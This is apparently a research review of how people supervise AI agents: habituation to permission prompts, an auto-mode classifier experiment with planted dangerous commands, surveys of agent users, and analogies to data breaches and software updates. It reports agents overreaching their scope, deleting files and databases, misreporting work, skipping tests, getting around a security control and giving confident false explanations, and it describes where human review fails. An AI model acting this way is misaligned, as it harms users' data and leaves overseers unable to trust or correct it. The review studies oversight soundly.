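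Their second experiment measured behavior over three weeks, as 102 students installed and ranked apps on their own phones from an app store the researchers had secretly built. The researchers told them to refuse any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. Students saw about five permission warnings each weekday, or 71 in total. They rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 64% at the end. They were more likely to reject a risky app after a break of a day or more.

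About half of the students saw warnings that always looked the same, and by the end they rejected only 55% of risky apps. The other students, whose warnings kept changing in appearance, still rejected 76%.

This comparison helps to separate inattention from a changed view of the risk. The seemingly risky apps were safe, so students who installed one suffered no harm and might have concluded that the danger was exaggerated, much as people come to neglect other rare events. But students in both groups could have drawn that conclusion, and only the look of their warnings differed. The gap of 21 percentage points is therefore probably mostly due to attention, unless the livelier warnings also seemed more serious. Either inattention or a changed view of the risk could explain the fall from 87% to 76%.

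According to *The Fog of Warnings*, people who get used to ordinary notifications also respond less to security warnings, even if they can consciously tell the two apart. The effect is weaker when warnings look different from notifications or require a different action.

Agents' approval prompts are poorly designed for holding attention. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval systems, notes that most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. A request to delete a database can therefore look much like a request to list the files in a folder. Agent users may also see more prompts in an afternoon than Vance's students saw in three weeks, without an overnight break for their attention to recover.

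### A dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an AI model called a classifier judges whether each action is safe or risky, in place of the user. It is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. In October, the company said it would extend auto mode to most of its Claude apps.

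Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. They coded in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did not run the dangerous command.

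Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, which is enough to calculate how many commands both stopped.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
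| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. If they had reviewed everything auto mode let through and responded as they did in the test, the number of dangerous commands stopped would have risen only from 937 to 943. A human reviewer who approves nearly everything adds little protection beyond that of an automatic reviewer.

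Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with habituation. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic doesn't explain how the timing was chosen. Testers who clicked through prompts fastest may have been more likely to reach 50 of them. If so, part of the drop reflects differences between testers rather than changes in their attention.

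The 13.6% may also be too low for people doing their own work, since the testers had no files of their own to lose. Laboratory studies of browser warnings had the same problem. Akhawe and Felt describe two in which 55% to 80% of participants clicked past a Firefox certificate warning, compared with 33% for a similar warning in ordinary use. In one study, 46% of participants said they had clicked because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. However, Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

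A fair comparison also needs the number of safe commands that auto mode blocked, because a reviewer that refused every command would catch all the dangerous ones and still be useless. Anthropic doesn't report this number for the experiment. It says that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block, but not how many of those blocks were mistaken.

The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and people with riskier work may have preferred to approve each step themselves, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

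### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate alone can't show whether people are careful. Suppose Emma and Farid each receive 1,000 prompts, 20 of which they should refuse. Emma reads them all and refuses those 20, plus 10 harmless ones because she would rather do the job another way. Farid reads nothing and refuses 30 at random, so on average he catches fewer than one of the 20. Both have an approval rate of 97%. The experiment with a planted command is much better evidence, because it measures how often people refuse something they clearly should.

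Users are far less likely to approve when Claude Code proposes a plan for a whole task. They reject 39% of plans, so they don't approve everything they are shown. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, and users may reject it just because they want something built differently. This suggests that people read when they have a real choice to make, but it doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous step in a plan.

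Tired users can also give an agent more authority just to stop the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for operating-system commands. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that, of 16 agent users questioned before an experiment, only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them.

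Unlike "allow once", which approves a single action, "Always Allow" approves every similar action from then on, so a user who clicks it carelessly may give an agent wide access without ever deciding that this was safe. *Options, Not Clicks* tests a system meant to limit the harm from such clicks by restricting "Always Allow" to a limited area, such as one project's files or email to one company. Participants gave standing permission about three and a half times as often as with an ordinary prompt, and 15 of the 16 preferred the new system. If the boundaries are sensible, users can see fewer prompts without giving the agent access to everything.

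### What users say they read

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. They put the survey's questions about permission to the 107 respondents who had seen an agent ask for permission or were not sure whether they had.

| What respondents said about permission requests | Share of the 107 |
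|---|---|
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

Users can become less careful overall and still check deletions closely, and at least 11 of the 107 must have reported both. If users' attention is limited, it makes sense to focus it on the requests that could do the most damage. One interviewee recalled worrying about permissions at first, but then repeatedly seeing the same kinds of request: "So after that, I stopped caring."

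This strategy works only if people can spot dangerous requests at a glance. A request to delete a folder is easy to recognize, but a request to run a script may not show that the script deletes one. The survey also measured what people believe about themselves. Three quarters of respondents said they look harder at risky requests, yet most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous one. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the people and settings were different, but participants in the six-task coding experiment were also confident about work whose defects they had missed. Salerno and colleagues think the share who have become less careful is probably an underestimate.

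Time pressure matters as well as repetition. One interviewee described reading none of the agent's output when they had three hours to deliver something. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn developers against treating repeated approval as a preference. A product that learns from past clicks which actions to allow automatically may permanently allow actions that a user approved only out of fatigue.

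The interviews contain little evidence about what might restore attention, though one practitioner had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. Nobody has yet compared how closely the same users read approval prompts before and after a mishap of their own.

Even a user who reads every approval request will miss some overreach, because an agent doesn't need to ask before doing things its permissions already allow. Two interviewees had agents that did more than they were asked without breaking a permission rule. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others too. The other found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files.

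### Reading the request and approving it anyway

Prompts could hardly have worn down the participants in Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, because the session lasted about 11 minutes. The 113 participants were American adults who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, described in plain language. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach because nobody had asked for them.

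Yan compared three ways of giving permission. One group of 34 people decided on all 18 actions. For a second group of 44, an AI model approved eight necessary actions and passed the other ten, including every action that overreached, to the participant. The remaining 35 people first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

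The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when a prompt asked them about it.

| Overreach action | Asked about everything | AI model reviewed first | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
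| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote rules approved the most overreach, and 33 of the 35 approved at least one overreaching action. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", so the rules rarely settled a decision in advance.

The rule-writing group's 67% is not directly comparable with the other groups' figures, because participants who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so those still being asked may have been more permissive. Counting every overreach action avoids this problem. In the rule-writing group, 60% of these actions went ahead, either because the participant approved them or because an "allow" rule let them through, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups. After Yan corrected for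 multiple comparisons, the difference from the group that decided on everything remained statistically significant, but the difference from the group with AI review did not.

Fatigue doesn't explain these approvals well. The rule-writers saw fewer prompts than the people who decided on everything (an average of 10.9, compared with 18) and spent slightly longer on each (about 9 seconds, compared with about 8), though the 8-second figure includes more easy decisions, such as whether to search the inbox. Yan couldn't determine why the rule-writers approved more. Perhaps having written rules made them feel protected. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling didn't indicate how much overreach they had let through.

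Many of these approvals were probably deliberate. Few people would object to an assistant phoning the airport, and a user who agrees to a $12 insurance policy may want it. But some participants changed their minds within minutes. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked everyone how an assistant should handle examples of such actions. Participants in the rule-writing group later received approval requests for 56 overreach actions that they themselves had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

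People seem to find a specific request harder to refuse than a general one, at least when the money and the messages are imaginary. These participants also had no history of mishaps with the assistant that could have taught them overreach was harmless. Researchers testing whether mishaps make agent users more tolerant therefore have to measure users' initial tolerance, which may already be high.

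### When the agent did not have to ask

Users who turn off approval prompts can no longer become habituated to them, but they also lose the chance to refuse. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their file access. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest demonstrated a possible attack or pointed out a weakness.

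Zhong and colleagues judged that a failure of user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent did ask, but its prompt contained too little information about what the command would do to the files. Six reports involved both. Poor prompts are a separate problem from habituation, since even a fresh, attentive user could have approved them. Grigorev's case showed that a clear prompt isn't always enough either.

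The 80 reports don't show that auto-approval is especially dangerous. They make up 28% of the total, and Anthropic says that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off. If a quarter of all agent use ran that way, about a quarter of the accidents would involve auto-approval even if it didn't affect safety. The two figures come from different products and periods, so comparing them can't show that auto-approval is safe either.

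The reports show why it matters to stop an action before it runs. Among cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell when the user noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed immediately, but the command had already run. Among cases where they could tell whether the files were recoverable, 31% were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort, and in 40% at least part of the loss was permanent.

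## How do people respond when ordinary software fails them?

After a mishap, the user of an AI agent decides whether to keep using it and whether to be more careful with it. Customers of shops, banks and software companies have long faced the same two decisions, and one is often a poor predictor of the other.

### Staying with a company after a data breach

A data breach exposes people's personal information, often because someone has hacked a company that holds it. *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (Ablon, Heaton and colleagues, 2016) draws on a 2015 survey of 2,038 American adults by the research organization RAND. It describes how the 998 who had ever received a breach notice responded to their latest one.

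| Response to the most recent breach | Share of the 998 |
|---|---|
| Stopped dealing with the company | 11% |
| Gave it less business | 23% |
| Gave it as much business as before | 65% |
| Gave it more business | 1% |
| Felt satisfied with its response | 77% |
| Changed a password or PIN | 51% |
| Took no protective step | 22% |

Since 78% took some protective step and only 11% left, at least 67% stayed and took such a step, and at least 11% stayed and did nothing. A company that looked only at its customer numbers could not tell these two groups apart.

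Many people also had reasons to stay that were unrelated to accepting the risk. One respondent wrote, "I cannot change my health insurance." People who had lost health information put the cost of the inconvenience at a median of $1,000, compared with $500 overall. Yet only 27% of them left the company or gave it less business, compared with 37% of people who had lost credit card details, probably because changing doctors or insurers is harder than changing shops.

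All of this relies on people's memories, and they may remember being more careful than they were. Of those offered free credit monitoring, 62% said they had accepted it. An official at Experian, which sells such services, said that often fewer than 10% do, though the two figures may describe different groups of people.

Breach notices have since become routine. In the RAND survey, 26% of adults recalled receiving one in the previous year. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* (2026) puts the share at 80% of 1,040 consumers, and nearly 40% had received three to five. The samples differ, so the comparison is only a rough measure of the increase.

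There is little sign that data breach notices have made people more careful. In the Identity Theft Resource Center's *Data Breach Notice Research Findings* (2021), 48% of consumers had changed the password on the breached account, about the same as the 51% in RAND's survey six years earlier. Another 16% had done nothing. Only 3% had frozen their credit, the step experts recommend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Less than Half of Consumers Change Passwords Post-Breach*.

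NetSec.News' *ITRC Reports Record Number of U.S. Data Breaches in 2025* lists the reasons people in the newest survey gave for doing nothing after a breach notice: fatigue (48%), a feeling that nothing would help (46%), a belief that the breach was not serious (42%) and suspicion that the notice was a scam (36%). Only the third is clearly a judgment that the risk was low. Someone who feels helpless may be very worried and still do nothing, so inaction after a failure is poor evidence that people have come to accept the risk.

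### Waiting for harm to appear

In 2017 hackers stole the data of more than 146 million people from Equifax, one of the three main companies that compile Americans' credit records. People could not leave Equifax, because it collects their records whether or not they want it to. A few months after the breach, Zou, Mhaidli and colleagues interviewed 24 people for *I've Got Nothing to Lose* (2018). Nineteen of them named identity theft as a consequence, but 14 had taken no active step to protect themselves.

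One of the stronger precautions was a credit freeze, which blocks the checks lenders run before opening an account. At the time, a freeze typically cost $5 to $10 at each of the three companies, and only one participant had paid to freeze her records at all three after the breach. Besides cost, another obstacle was that 17 participants did not assume the breach had affected them, some because they thought thieves would prefer richer victims. Four had a better reason, since Equifax's website had told them they were safe, although its results were inconsistent. *Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory* (2024) finds similar obstacles in other research, including the tedium of taking precautions.

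Six participants had noticed nothing bad since the breach and took this as a sign that they didn't need to act. "I wait until something bad happens and then I will react to it," one said. She suspected this was not the best approach but kept doing it.

A few months without fraud are weak evidence that a stolen Social Security number is safe, because a thief can use it years later. Waiting to see whether harm follows makes more sense when the damage shows at once. If an agent deletes a folder and everything is still in place a week later, the user can be fairly confident that the backup worked. If the agent pastes a password into a public file, a week without apparent trouble means only that nobody has used the password yet, or that the user hasn't noticed.

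Taking one precaution led three participants to neglect others. The woman who had frozen her records stopped checking them because she assumed the freeze was working and didn't want the hassle of worrying. But a freeze doesn't prevent tax fraud or charges on an existing card. An agent user who installs a hook to check file edits and then stops reading the agent's emails would make a similar mistake.

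Trust changed separately from all of this. Nine participants trusted Equifax less. One trusted it more, reasoning that a company that had just been breached would be more careful than one that had not. Another distrusted Equifax so much that he turned down its free credit monitoring, which left him less protected than he could have been.

### Bad updates and the good ones that follow

Skipping software updates is a clearer case of a precaution that creates a new risk. In *Betrayed by Updates*, Vaniea, Rader and Wash (2014) interviewed 37 Windows users, all graduate students in non-technical subjects, about when and why they installed updates. Many had learned from a bad update to avoid later ones.

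Participants complained most often about iTunes, Apple's media player. Version 11 removed the sidebar that people used to find their music, and several participants had installed it without knowing anything would move. One ignored iTunes updates afterwards because she didn't think she needed them. Another could no longer manage her old iPod with the new version, and began refusing every iTunes update because she was "mad at them".

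Their reaction was sensible as far as the sidebar was concerned. None of them connected iTunes with security, but its store displays web pages, and attackers can exploit faults in the code that displays them. One earlier update, version 10.7, had fixed 163 security faults, most of them in that code. People who refuse updates to keep a familiar layout also miss fixes like these.

Users who avoid bad updates also tend to miss good ones, for two reasons. Some updates are technically cumulative, so a user cannot install the latest without installing all the earlier ones. Vaniea and colleagues add that updates are "user cumulative", meaning that a person who has decided against updating a program once tends to keep refusing. Companies could solve the first problem by releasing security fixes separately, but the second would remain as long as users can't tell a security fix from a new layout.

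The participants described their behaviour from memory, and people don't always manage to do what they intend. *Out of the Loop* (Wash, Rader and colleagues, 2014) compared the beliefs of 37 Windows users with logs from their computers. Twenty-eight misunderstood what their computer was doing, and more than half could not manage it as they intended.

Agent users can make the same kind of trade without noticing. A programmer whose agent wrongly deletes a branch might forbid it to use Git at all. The agent can then no longer delete branches, but it also stops saving a version of the project after each change. Suppose it used to delete a branch in 1 task in 1,000, losing the programmer an hour each time, and makes a bad edit in 1 task in 100. Undoing a bad edit takes 5 minutes with a saved version and 2 hours without one. The ban prevents the mistake the programmer saw, but it raises the expected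 loss from about 7 seconds per task to 72.

This complicates the hypothesis that mishaps teach caution. If a user narrows an agent's access after a mishap, a survey would count the change as a precaution, but whether it makes the user safer depends on what else the access was for.

### Can a good repair leave customers happier?

Marketing researchers have long debated whether a company can benefit from a failure if it repairs the damage well enough. In the service recovery paradox, customers who experience a failure and an excellent repair end up more satisfied than if nothing had gone wrong. One explanation is that customers compare the repair with what they expected. If they expected an argument and got an immediate refund, the pleasant surprise can outweigh the original annoyance.

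de Matos, Henrique and Rossi (2007), in *Service Recovery Paradox*, pooled the studies that had tested this. They expressed each result as a correlation, where a positive number means that customers with a well-repaired failure scored higher than customers with no failure, and a negative number means that they scored lower. They left out one study because it had about 48,000 participants and would have swamped the rest.

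| Setting | Satisfaction | Intention to buy again |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 0.495 (4 samples) | 0.324 (2 samples) |
| Restaurants | 0.044 (5 samples) | 0.160 (2 samples) |
| Other services | −0.057 (9 samples) | −0.112 (8 samples) |
| All | 0.125 (18 samples) | −0.072 (12 samples) |

Overall, a well-repaired failure raised satisfaction by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which was statistically significant, but it did not make customers more likely to say they would buy again. De Matos and colleagues treat the small negative effect on this intention as not significant, although their published range, −0.143 to −0.002, just excludes zero. Either way, customers can be pleased with how a company handled a problem without wanting to risk another one.

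The benefit for satisfaction also came almost entirely from four hotel samples, and was close to zero for restaurants and other services. Hotels may be better able to make up for a mistake, for example with a free upgrade, but with so few samples the difference could also come from how researchers ran those studies.

Even in hotels, the paradox applies only when the company fixes the problem extremely well. It gives companies no reason to welcome failures, because many dissatisfied customers never complain and many fixes disappoint.

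De Matos and colleagues draw on earlier studies to propose that the paradox is more likely when the failure is mild, is the customer's first, seems unlikely to recur and could not have been prevented by the company. They had too few studies to test these conditions together. A minor agent mishap often meets the first condition and may meet the second. It is less likely to meet the third, because an agent that has overreached once may well do so again.

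### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

Experiments on forecasting suggest that people can be much quicker to give up on a machine than on a person. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants watched forecasts being made by an algorithm, a person, both or neither. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had watched the algorithm, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person.

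People lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake. This aversion, unlike the hot stove effect, appeared in people who chose the worse forecaster despite having good evidence.

Breach victims mostly stayed, while these participants often switched, most likely because switching took them no effort. The experimenters had a human forecaster ready for them, whereas a patient who leaves an insurer has to find another and hand over the same personal information again. Agent users are somewhere in between, because they can stop using the agent in a moment, but somebody then has to do the work.

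People don't necessarily start out suspicious of machines. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. These participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, so the result is consistent with the earlier finding if seeing mistakes is what makes people stop relying on algorithms.

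The second limit is that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they have some control over its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) let some participants adjust an imperfect algorithm's forecasts. These participants were considerably more likely to use the algorithm than those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and their own forecasts were better as a result. How much they could adjust the forecasts made little difference to whether they used the algorithm or how satisfied they were.

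If agent users respond as the forecasters did, permission prompts may help to keep them using an agent after a mishap, even if the prompts provide little protection. The forecasters could safely accept only a little control because the algorithm forecast better than they did. A user who approves prompts without reading them gets the same reassurance, but the prompts then stop very little, as happened with most of Anthropic's testers.

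### Apologies and justified trust

Trust is justified when it matches how reliable something is. A user can trust an agent too little as well as too much, so a good repair should move trust towards the right level instead of just raising it.

An apology alone doesn't seem to satisfy customers much. Ablon and colleagues asked respondents how satisfied they would be with six possible responses to a breach. Measures to prevent a repeat would highly satisfy 68% of them, free credit monitoring 64% and immediate notice 63%. The two least satisfying responses were an apology alone and a donation to an organization that promotes cybersecurity. The responses were hypothetical, but respondents' comments were consistent with these ratings, and several asked for an honest account of what had happened and what the company would change.

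In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had participants work alongside a robot that kept making mistakes and responded to each with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. After repeated mistakes, none of these responses fully restored participants' view of the robot as trustworthy. Denials worked worst, and the other three came to have similar effects.

The participants were arguably right not to trust the robot fully again, because it kept making mistakes after it had apologized. Their ratings of its trustworthiness can't show whether they would have checked its work more closely, which matters more for their safety.

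How much an apology should reassure a user depends on whether a faulty agent would be less likely to offer one. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that the fault that made her agent delete the photographs has been fixed. If the agent would apologize just as readily either way, its apology should not change her estimate. Now suppose she tests the agent by asking it to clear temporary files from a copy of the same folder. If a fixed agent would pass 90% of the time and an unfixed one 20% of the time, a pass should raise her estimate to 82%.

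A language model can easily produce a fluent apology after any error, so the apology's wording carries little information of this kind. An explanation can carry more, because a user who knows why something went wrong can check the cause and guard against it. But explanations are useful only if they are true, and Lemkin's experience shows that an agent can be confident and wrong about what happened. A false explanation can do more harm than a bare apology because it can lead the user to fix the wrong thing.

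Repairs also differ in whether they make another failure less likely. Restoring Ana's folder reduces the harm but does not change what the agent is likely to do next. Stopping the agent from deleting anything outside a temporary folder does change it, and she can confirm that the limit works. Replit's refund did nothing to prevent another deletion, but separating test databases from live ones made one less likely. Customers in the RAND survey preferred responses that prevent a recurrence, so the response that satisfies people can also be the one that should reassure them. However, a user who sees the restored folder may wrongly assume that someone has also dealt with the cause.

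### How agents differ from other software

Nearly half of those who ignored their breach notices felt that nothing they did would help. Agent users have more control, because they grant the agent its authority and can revoke its access to a password or folder the same day without giving up the agent. People whose data Equifax held had no such option. But that authority also makes a mishap more dangerous, because it can affect anything the agent has access to. A bad iTunes update could hide someone's music, while an agent with access to their email could also write to their clients by mistake.

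Agents' errors also vary more than ordinary software's. The iTunes update removed the same sidebar from every computer, so one participant could read other people's complaints online and decide not to install it. An agent may handle the same request well nine times and badly the tenth, which makes other users' experience a less reliable guide and repairs hard to verify. If an agent overreaches in 1 in 20 attempts at a task, it has a 60% chance of completing ten attempts without a problem, even with no repair. A user would need to see 59 clean attempts in a row before the chance of an unrepaired agent producing such a run fell below 5%. A fixed limit on what the agent can access is easier to test.

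The cases also differ in how much the user is to blame. A person whose insurer is hacked or whose hotel room is double-booked has usually done nothing wrong, whereas Grigorev helped cause the loss of his database and blamed himself. In the service research that de Matos and colleagues review, customers forgave a failure more readily when they thought the company had little control over it, so a user who feels responsible may be more inclined to forgive the agent too.

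Taking the blame can be useful, as it was for Grigorev, who tightened his safeguards afterwards, but it can also hide a fault in the product. Many of the users in Yan's GitHub episodes could not see what a control covered. They might reasonably have blamed their own setup, rewritten their instructions and kept the agent without telling the developers that the control was confusing.

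## What do surveys and usage records of agent users show?

Studies of customers, drivers and machine operators offer only indirect evidence about people who use AI agents. In 2026, researchers surveyed agent users about failures and analysed records of millions of users' interactions with agents.

### What people complain about

Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts by 82,951 people, written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, several of them devoted to coding. The researchers sorted an initial 120 complaints themselves, then had a language model search larger samples for kinds of failure they had missed. They ended up with 23 kinds of failure in seven groups. They counted a complaint only if it concerned the way an agent had carried out a task, so a complaint that an agent simply couldn't fix a bug did not qualify.

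A classifier then found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts. The researchers set it to avoid false alarms, and in a test on 95 posts it missed about a third of the failures that human readers had identified.

| Group | Examples | Share of the 6,623 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | Running on without progress, wasting money, stopping early | 29.0% |
| Adherence | Ignoring an instruction, departing from an agreed plan | 26.8% |
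| Misrepresentation | Reporting work it had not done | 17.3% |
| Limits of authority | Doing extra work, taking a drastic step without asking | 15.7% |
| Social norms | Flattery, overconfidence | 6.8% |
| Exposure of information | Revealing a customer's details | 2.5% |
| Gaming the goal | Passing a test by skipping it | 1.9% |

The group on limits of authority also includes asking for permission too often, which is the opposite of overreach. Without those cases, overreach accounts for 14.4% of the failures. Some cases of ignored instructions would also count as overreach, such as rewriting files that the user had told the agent to leave alone.

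Over the 18 months, the adherence group's share of complaints fell from 31% to 21%, while the share about stopping and resources rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents got better at following instructions and that users responded by giving them larger tasks. If so, users gave agents more authority as the agents improved, but did not necessarily become more tolerant of overreach.

### Failures people had lived through

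In July and August 2026, the researchers surveyed 73 people, most of whom used agents at least daily. Each person rated five kinds of failure, giving 365 sets of ratings. For each kind, they read a definition and a short scenario that a language model had written from Reddit posts. They then said whether they had experienced such a failure and rated how serious it was, how easy it was to notice, and how willing they would be to delegate similar tasks afterwards.

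Participants had experienced the failure in 187 of the 365 cases, found it plausible in 114 and found it implausible in 64. Those who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less severe, on a five-point scale, than those who only found it plausible, and were 0.87 points more willing to delegate again. Compared with those who found the failure implausible, they rated it 0.84 points less severe and were 0.98 points more willing to delegate again.

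The statistical model accounted for differences between kinds of failure and for some people giving lower ratings in general, so these figures can't be explained only by common failures being mild.

Across the 23 kinds of failure, more severe ones seemed harder to notice (correlation −0.61). Getting around a security control had the highest severity rating, 4.24 out of 5, and only 5 of the 17 people who rated it were aware of having experienced it. Asking for permission too often had a severity rating of 1.93. More people had experienced the kinds of failure that were easier to notice.

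Most of these noticeability ratings were impressions or guesses, and people may consider a failure more serious because they imagine it going unnoticed. But if the ratings are roughly right, users learn about agents from a set of failures that overrepresents mild and obvious ones.

Users also forget many of those mishaps. When asked at the start to describe a failure without any prompting, the 73 participants together named only 14 of the 23 kinds, although every kind had happened to at least one of them. How often people recalled a kind of failure had almost no relation to how many had experienced it (correlation −0.06). An open question such as "Has an agent ever overstepped?" would therefore miss many mishaps. Users may also fail to think of these mishaps when deciding what to delegate.

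### Four explanations for the lower ratings

Mittal and colleagues liken the result to the description-experience gap. The comparison is loose because that gap is about how people weigh the chance of an outcome, while the survey respondents rated how bad the failure was. At least four explanations could account for the lower severity ratings, and each leads to a prediction that further data could confirm.

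| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Habituation: people react less to a failure they have met repeatedly | Ratings keep falling the more often someone has met the failure |
| Learned coping: people find ways to prevent or repair the failure | Ratings fall mainly for failures that the user can now handle |
| Milder events: the failures people experienced were less serious than the ones others imagined | The gap closes when everyone rates the same incident |
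| Survivorship: people with the worst experiences stopped using agents | The gap narrows when the survey includes former users |

The survey collected some of the data needed to test for habituation. Participants could report experiencing a failure "once or twice", "several times" or "many times", but the main analysis combines these answers. If people who had experienced a failure many times rated it no lower than those who had experienced it once or twice, habituation would be an unlikely explanation.

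People who had experienced a failure also rated it 0.48 points easier to notice than did people who only found it plausible. This may not count against habituation, even though a user who has stopped paying attention should notice less, because people can report only the failures they noticed. If an agent switches off a security check for 100 users and 20 spot it, those 20 will say they have experienced the failure and that it was noticeable, while the other 80 may say they have not experienced it.

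One participant's account fits learned coping well. After an agent exceeded its limits, this person listed everything it had changed, discarded all of it and redid the original fix by hand. The repair took work, but the participant knew exactly what to do. They rated the failure "slightly serious" and were somewhat likely to delegate again. However, someone who had grown used to cleaning up after an agent might give the same rating.

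The survey's wording makes the third explanation hard to dismiss. People who had experienced a failure described the most recent one and rated how serious it had been. The rest rated how serious such a failure would be if it happened to them. One scenario about an agent departing from its plan ended with the loss of an entire live database. A participant whose agent had once done two steps in the wrong order could truthfully report having experienced this kind of failure, and would then rate that minor incident. A participant with no such experience would probably have been thinking of the lost database when giving a rating.

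The scenarios may also have been worse than typical incidents because people are more likely to post about a failure that caused them some loss. It would have been easy to separate the two effects by asking everyone to rate the scenario and then asking those with experience to rate their own incident.

The sample consisted of current, heavy users, so it may understate severity by leaving out people who gave up on agents after a bad failure. Suppose 100 people have the same kind of failure, and 60 rate its severity at 2 while 40 rate it at 4, for an average of 2.8. If 6 of the first group and 20 of the second give up on agents, the average among those who remain falls to 2.5. For it to fall by 0.6 points, to 2.2, 34 of the second group would have to leave, with the same 6 departures from the first. Survivorship alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap in severity, although the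 sample was also less likely to include people who had only cut back from daily use.

Surveying only daily users of agents could distort the answers about delegation more. Someone who stopped delegating entirely after a failure would not qualify, so the survey was bound to miss most people who reacted most strongly. It could still include those who stopped delegating one kind of task but continued with others.

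The four explanations have different implications for safety. If the incidents were milder, the low ratings were accurate. If people had learned to cope, they were right to worry less for as long as their remedies worked. Survivorship doesn't require anyone's opinion to have changed. Only habituation would mean that experience had dulled people's reaction to an unchanged danger. The survey most supports milder incidents and learned coping, but it doesn't rule out any of the four.

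### What users changed after a failure

Participants also described how they had recovered and what they had changed or would change in the longer term. Among people who had experienced the failure, the most common long-term remedy was giving the agent better instructions, at 36% of those proposed. Others checked the agent's work more or restricted its permissions.

The safeguard people suggested depended on how their agent had failed. Those whose agents had exceeded their authority tended to suggest tighter permissions, while those whose agents had misreported their work or gamed a goal tended to suggest checking the output themselves. Like the spacecraft trainees, people seem to draw fairly specific lessons from a failure.

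People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose changing the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one favoured instructions and checking. Mittal and colleagues see the experienced users as more pragmatic. But agents sometimes ignore instructions, and this accounted for 13% of the failures in the Reddit posts. In Yan's GitHub episodes, several users got into trouble by treating a written instruction as though the software enforced it. A user who responds to a deleted folder by writing "never delete folders" may feel protected even though the agent can still delete them.

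The user may also intend the instruction as a stopgap, to be backed up with checking. The participant who discarded the agent's changes wrote stricter limits into the instructions and began routinely reviewing every change instead of relying on the agent's summary. Another told the agent to agree on the design before writing code, limited its time and required approval before it expanded the task. These users don't sound complacent, yet both were willing to delegate again. Whether they kept up these habits is unknown, because each person answered the survey only once and their logs were unavailable.

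### More automatic approval, more interruptions

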